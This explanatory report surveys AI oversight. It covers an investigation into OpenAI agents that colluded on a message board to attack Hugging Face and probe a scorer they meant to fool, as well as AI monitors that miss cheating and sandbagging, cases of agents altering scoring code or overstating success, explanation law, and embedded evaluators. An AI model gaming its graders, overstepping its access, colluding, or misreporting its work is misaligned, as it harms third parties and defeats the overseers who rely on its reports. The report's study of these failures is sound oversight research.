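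The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. The typical error was about 12 seconds, although a few estimates were off by hours. The team also found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small-scale experiments.

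### Inferring the motive

Based on the order of events, Wijk and colleagues disagreed with early accounts of the attack, including The Decoder's, about the agents' motive. Those accounts gave the obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of the board's creation, agents on it had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. This was about two days before most of them joined the attack, so they had little need of stolen answers. They held back from submitting the flags because they believed another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They wanted to know how the scoring worked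 so that they could fool it. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' reasoning pointed the same way. The researchers had an AI agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
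| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone doesn't show which of the two leading explanations is right, since most agents expressed both motives. When the AI reader had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's chain of thought may not give its real reason.

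The agents' actions are better evidence. Some gave up their own chance of passing to send the others information about the scorer, which an agent trying only to find the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do.

The transcripts also show that the agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it should continue even though the infrastructure was out of scope, because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. At least one other agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

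Investigators could have tested the explanation directly if they'd had access to the model behind most of the agents. They would have told copies of the agents that nobody would read their transcripts. If the copies then stopped targeting Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence that the supposed scorer was the motive. Anthropic ran similar experiments by replaying its own models' break-ins with edited evidence. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

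### The terms of the investigation

Shortly before the first visit, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. The Decoder's account of the proposal is useful to compare with what happened at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
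| Complete transcripts | A bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without some of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and said that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

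The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. It also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

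Critics objected that a company under investigation shouldn't choose the dates, approve the questions, edit the result or decide whether to invite the investigators back. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits "terrifying". They also point out that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

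METR's researchers thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and said they had disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, they said, but they stood by their conclusions.

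The critics are right that the terms left out the most important question, which is how OpenAI came to train models that would do this. But the precedent has some value. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and it supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts only after the researchers measured how little the first set covered. Investigators who accept the files they are offered without measuring what is missing would not have that evidence to support a request for more.

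### AI models as readers

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for the investigation, and some of it was wrong. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not clearly say that it was deceptive for an agent to use stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

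GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to protect the agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They warned that relying on AI could weaken their findings, but said they couldn't have done the work in the time without it (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

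An agent's reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic had an AI reviewer search more than 140,000 transcripts for break-ins during its hacking exercises, and it missed some. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that the reviewer flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which called the surroundings simulated, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. In other cases, seeing the reasoning helps a reviewer catch misconduct, so it seems safest to have the reviewer read each transcript with and without the reasoning and look closely at the ones where its verdict changes.

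Despite these faults, testers already use AI readers widely. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using them to find agents that cheat in the center's tests. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected misconduct in transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. They looked for two kinds of misconduct: cheating on a task, and sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on purpose.

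The best of the readers caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging when set to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts. In one example that every reader caught, OpenAI's o3 had altered the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, since researchers typically produce it by telling a model to fail and then deleting the instruction from the record. Detection rates could be quite different when a model sandbags without being told to.

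### Ten bad transcripts in 10,000

How useful an 80% detection rate with 5% false alarms is depends on how common the misconduct is. If 10 of a company's 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, reviewers can expect to catch about 8 of them, along with about 500 false alarms.

| | Bad | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,490 | about 9,492 |
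| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reader catches eight of the ten bad transcripts. But only 1.6% of the transcripts it flags are bad, so someone has to review about 508 to find those eight, and nobody will review the other two. Making the reader flag transcripts more readily might catch those two, but it would also produce many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suited to jobs where it is vital to catch nearly every case.

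A second AI reader could check the flagged transcripts. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would cut the false alarms from 500 to 25 and still flag six of the eight bad transcripts. But similar models are likely to make similar mistakes, as the two analysis agents did with the stolen credentials.

Hall and Thompson think AI readers are much more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. This works because false alarms can be subtracted. If a fraction p of transcripts is bad, the fraction that the reader flags will be

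F = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

and so p = (F − 0.05) / 0.75.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the reader flags 1,600 of those and 400 good ones, then F is 0.2 and the formula gives the true rate of 20%. Chance would move this estimate by only about one percentage point either way. The company can estimate the rate without knowing which 400 of the flagged transcripts were good.

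The reader would flag about 508 transcripts if 10 were bad and about 500 if none were. Chance alone can easily move the count by 40 in either direction, so the company couldn't tell the two situations apart.

Collecting more transcripts would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't correct for a small error in the company's false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 6% and the company believes it is 5%, the reader will flag 600 of 10,000 innocent transcripts, and the formula will give an estimate of about 133 bad ones when there are none. The same error would change the estimate for the common behaviour only from 20% to 21%.

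Many real problems fall between these two cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and a similar share contained severe cases of agents overstating their success. In one case of overstated success, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. For the reader in the example, a true rate of 2% would appear as 3.3% if the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, people would first have to read about 7,300 problem-free transcripts and confirm that they were problem-free.

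## What explanations and records does the law demand?

Most of the tests and records described so far are voluntary, but some laws let people affected by a decision demand reasons, and let regulators demand documents, logs and sometimes access to the system. These laws rarely specify a method, so a company has to work out which tests would produce the required information.

### The €10 phone contract

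An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court papers call CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, although the assessment had found her unfit for the contract.

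The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule. Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already explained enough. The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* set out what the company had to explain.

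CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It had to let her understand which of her personal data the system had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted much more, including the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same rule, so that CK could check the company's account. The CJEU didn't adopt this list. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

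That is a counterfactual explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet could produce one by running its system on altered versions of CK's data. It would have to use the system that assessed her rather than an imitation like the ones built to study Amazon's rankings, because equally accurate imitations can work differently. A rationale that a language model wrote afterwards would need testing before it could be called the procedure actually applied. Feature attributions are easier to read than a formula, but an applicant can't tell from a positive attribution for income whether a higher income would help.

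A company could still give a true but unhelpful answer. A lender could tell the man with 40 points on the hypothetical scorecard that changing only his gender or only his language wouldn't have reversed the refusal. If the lender instead reported how each change would affect his score, he would learn that both had counted against him. Dun & Bradstreet produced a score, so a court could reasonably ask for an explanation in terms of score changes.

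Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the applicant may see. An authority with the formula could also enter CK's data and compare the result with what the company told her. The judgment doesn't order such a check, but one would have exposed the contradiction in her case.

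This right mainly covers decisions that a system makes alone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier CJEU ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, a score counts as a decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty by saying that its customer made the final choice. A lender whose staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

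### Decisions that people make with AI

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which applies even when the system didn't decide alone. *Article 86*, as currently published on the European Commission's website, covers decisions that someone bases on the output of a "high-risk" system, a legal category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask whoever used the system to explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision.

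The system's role in a decision depends on how people use it as well as on the software. Suppose a loan officer sees a score before deciding. A record of what the officer saw and changed helps, but if the officer agreed with the score, it may not show whether the officer followed the score or reached the same conclusion independently. The lender could find out by giving its officers identical applications with different scores attached. If approvals drop from 70% to 20% when the score is low, the score has a large effect on the decisions, however the lender describes it in its procedures.

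An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the new right to explanation in Article 86 is unlikely to add much. The right covers only high-risk systems, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR already governs many of the relevant cases. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes a more ambitious view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which holds that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU read the GDPR that way because it also gives people a right to contest automated decisions. Article 86 includes no such right, so the argument is harder to make there.

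Few people, if any, can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but the article depends on that classification. The most natural reading is that the right formally exists but has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

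Even then, the right to an explanation under Article 86 may not cover older systems. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. Further copies of an unchanged model are also exempt. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A lender could keep using an old scoring system for years without owing anyone an Article 86 explanation, though the GDPR would still apply.

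### American refusal notices

When an American lender refuses someone credit, the applicant is entitled to know why, whether a person or a model made the decision. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons to be specific and to include the main ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or score enough points. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

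The regulation's official commentary accepts several ways of choosing those reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a scorecard passes anyone with at least 44 points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
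|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Credit history | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| Debts | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 31 | 45 | 44 |

The applicant's largest shortfall was in income (8 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but in credit history (7 points) when compared with all applicants. The notice could list all three factors, but if there were dozens, the choice of comparison group could determine which ones the applicant hears about. Merrick and Taly found the same baseline problem in Shapley values. Under the commentary, the lender chooses the comparison group.

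A neural network has no fixed points to compare, so a lender would probably use feature attribution to find its main reasons for refusing an applicant. The lender should repeat the calculation, since Hwang and colleagues got different leading factors from two runs on the same refusal. It should also enter a better value for each supposed reason and check that the applicant's score improves. A language model's stated reason isn't enough, because the commentary requires reasons that describe factors the lender actually considered.

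The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. Regulators can withdraw such advice, but the duty comes from the regulation, which makes no exception for lenders that can't explain their own models.

A notice under this rule needn't tell the applicant what would have led to approval. It can list low income as a reason without stating how much more the applicant needed. Regulations California adopted in 2025 go further by giving people a right to information about the logic of significant automated decisions and the outcome in their own case. The regulations gave businesses until January 2027 to comply.

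American banks also follow federal guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty models. Since 2011, regulators have asked banks to check that a model's design is sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. These checks suit a scorecard that predicts missed payments. Regulators revised the guidance on 17 April 2026, and the new version reportedly leaves out generative and agentic AI. If so, it covers a bank's scorecard but may not cover a language model that reads the same applications. The bank would still have to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, whichever model it used.

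### What European regulators can ask for

Regulators can see far more than applicants can, but the Digital Omnibus delayed much of this too. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, describes transparency as the main new duty that remained on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, the duties that matter most for testing stand as follows:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Explaining automated decisions under the GDPR | In force |
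| Testing the most capable general-purpose models and reporting serious incidents | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Testing, documenting and logging high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring high-risk systems after sale and reporting incidents | Formally since 2 August 2026, but dependent on the postponed classification |

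General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the EU began enforcing its rules for them on that date. Developers of the most capable models must run adversarial tests, which try to make a model misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU can therefore already enforce testing duties for the models behind many AI agents, but not yet for a lender's credit model.

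When the high-risk rules take effect, companies that sell credit models will have to test them against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Their technical documentation will have to include the test reports and cover possible discrimination. Paired tests and comparisons of outcomes between groups can supply evidence on discrimination. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

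The systems must also keep logs automatically. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. Those logs must include, for example, the input data that led to a match. A lender could therefore keep a lawful log that lacks the exact instructions or tool results needed to re-run a decision to refuse a loan.

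The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, unless another law sets a different one. That's short for a dispute like CK's, in which more than five years passed between the first court's decision and the CJEU's. A lender that wants to be able to defend its refusals should keep complete records for much longer, as far as data protection law allows.

After selling a high-risk system, the company must collect and analyse data on how it performs. Drift checks and monthly comparisons between groups fit this duty well. The original plan, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, was for the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies will be freer to adapt the plan to their system, but regulators will find the results harder to compare.

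### Incidents and evidence

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its high-risk system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The company must normally report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a company could have to report a discriminatory credit model even if nobody was physically hurt.

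A causal link is hard to establish from a transcript alone. The company would have to replay the events with something changed, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins, or re-run the affected decisions. Because a replay is little use if engineers have already altered the system, Article 73 forbids the company from altering it during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless the company tells the authorities first.

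Such a rule would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model involved and outside investigators couldn't run it. But Article 73 wouldn't have helped them, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market and this was an unreleased research model. It also requires only notice of a change, and doesn't entitle investigators to a working copy.

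A 2025 California law requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable models available, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As under the European rule, each report covers a particular event, and regulators may need further tests to find out why it happened.

### Access to the system itself

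The European Commission's *Article 74* gives regulators full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, which is a form of outside-the-box access. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after they have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for many questions about lending. A regulator can learn which facts a scorecard uses from documents, and how much they matter from tests, without reading any code. For a neural network, source code may add little, because what the network learned is in its weights. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. Another part of the Act gives certification bodies access to trained models and their "relevant parameters" as a last resort, so its drafters knew that these are different from source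 code. It is unclear whether a regulator could demand weights under its right to source code.

Lenders will usually answer to their country's financial supervisor. If a lender's system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the supervisor may not be able to get the information it needs about that model. According to SpringLex's copy of the Act, the supervisor can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

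The AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Omnibus lets it order these companies to give it access to their systems, explain how they work, and preserve data. It can also bring in independent experts. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company delays complying with an information request or inspection. Those powers would let it order a counterfactual test or a replay, though the text doesn't name any method.

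Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Finnish ombudsman who took up the loan case, can obtain documents about an AI system through the regulator responsible for it. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether a violation occurred, *Article 77* lets these bodies ask the regulator to organise technical tests, with their close involvement. This is the Act's most direct link between a suspected rights violation and a test of the system. For example, an ombudsman could ask for the same applications to go through a credit model twice, with only the applicants' language changed.

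### One decision and many

Most of the test results that these laws produce describe tendencies over many decisions, whereas CK wanted the reasons for one. Accuracy figures, error thresholds and drift checks all describe tendencies, as do the group comparisons required by New York City's law on hiring tools.

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are alike in every way that should matter, but a lender refuses 20 in one group and 30 in the other. The gap is evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show which of the 30 would have got a loan if they had been in the other group. The lender could also give each of the 30 an accurate explanation, such as "your income was £2,000 too low", without revealing that the other group had a lower threshold.

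Re-running all 200 logged applications with only the group changed would answer both questions. Each result would show one applicant whether their group had made the difference, and the results together would show how often it did. If the model never sees an applicant's group but uses something closely related, such as neighbourhood, the lender has to change that as well. This test takes little compute for a scorecard, but it requires complete records, so the gaps in the logging rules matter to applicants as well as regulators.

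With a language model, even an explanation of one decision describes how likely the outcome was. Suppose the model refuses an application in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when the income is higher. The lender can accurately tell the applicant that a higher income would have made refusal much less likely, but it can't point to a fact in the application that explains why this run ended in refusal when 40 others ended in approval. The CJEU required an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but it didn't have to decide what a company owes someone whose application the same system might have approved on another run.

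## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

Even where the law requires a test, the company that built or uses the system usually runs the test itself or chooses who will. People inside the company can see most of the system but answer to the company's managers, while people with no ties to the company are free to criticise it but often see no more of the system than a customer does.

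| Tester | Access | Who pays | Right to publish | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Usually the fullest | The company | What managers approve | None over managers |
| Contracted auditor | What the contract allows | Usually the company | What the contract allows | None |
| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the company | Agreed models, records and staff | Donors, in METR's case | Its own report, after redactions | None |
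| Government institute | Often unreleased models, by agreement | Taxpayers | Its own findings, within the agreement | Usually none, unlike a regulator |
| Outside researcher or journalist | Usually black-box | Universities, grants or newsrooms | The freest | None |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. AISI belongs to a network of institutes whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they don't entitle an institute to access a model.

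Contracted auditors have a different problem, because the client can influence what they examine. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, describes how a developer could hire an auditor to evaluate its safety controls, agree a narrow scope, and receive a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, and the auditor might have helped design the controls it evaluated.

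Making audits compulsory doesn't necessarily help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which requires audits but seems too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on things a model test doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors every agent.

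Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

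Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations. In August, it reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free access to models and free tokens to run them, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

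The comparison with bank supervisors is weak because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, a power banks don't have over their supervisors. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

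Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic. It is less clear whether METR's ties make it lenient. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its main claim, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for a much larger assessment.

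### What readers of a redacted report can check

METR published that assessment on 5 November. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

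Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, in line with the approach to transparency it published in October. It used this right to print a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may show more.

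The surviving numbers let readers see how firm the main conclusion is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects them:

| Calculation | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
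| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration seems likely, but the "twice as fast" figure depends on how METR did the analysis. At 1.1, the pace would have barely changed. METR also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check that guess from these figures, which measure only the size of the acceleration.

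In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report, which METR saw, was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

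The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Nobody outside the company would have known this without METR. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

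Readers can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could reach a different conclusion from the same material. Anthropic could show how much this matters by giving a second organisation the same access and letting both publish their conclusions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

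| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, and a public report |
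| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second project, which would test the monitoring of OpenAI's models. The project follows a proposal METR published in October. METR had already done one such stress test for OpenAI.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it's unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

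Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo might be able to establish this from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some private tests. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee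 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the report without redactions.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found another unreleased model behaving like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from critics about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee who isn't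 on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. One of its safety leads said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. That may be true, but an assessor who sees only what is relevant to an agreed claim is less likely to come across a problem nobody anticipated.

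### Three dismissals

Evaluators who interview staff also need those staff to be willing to talk. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the programme, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

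The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, they said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher may have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had forbidden. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, the company's rules and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

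### Deep access without leaks

Companies have good reason to be careful about access, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators are also targets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

With a controlled interface, the weights stay on the developer's machines. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about applicants' native language can send in a program that fits a probe and get back the probe's accuracy. The developer can record every request and limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take about five and a half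 years.

The drawback is that the developer can see what the auditor is testing. An auditor checking for discrimination by language may not want the lender to know this until the test is over. A third party could keep the records and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

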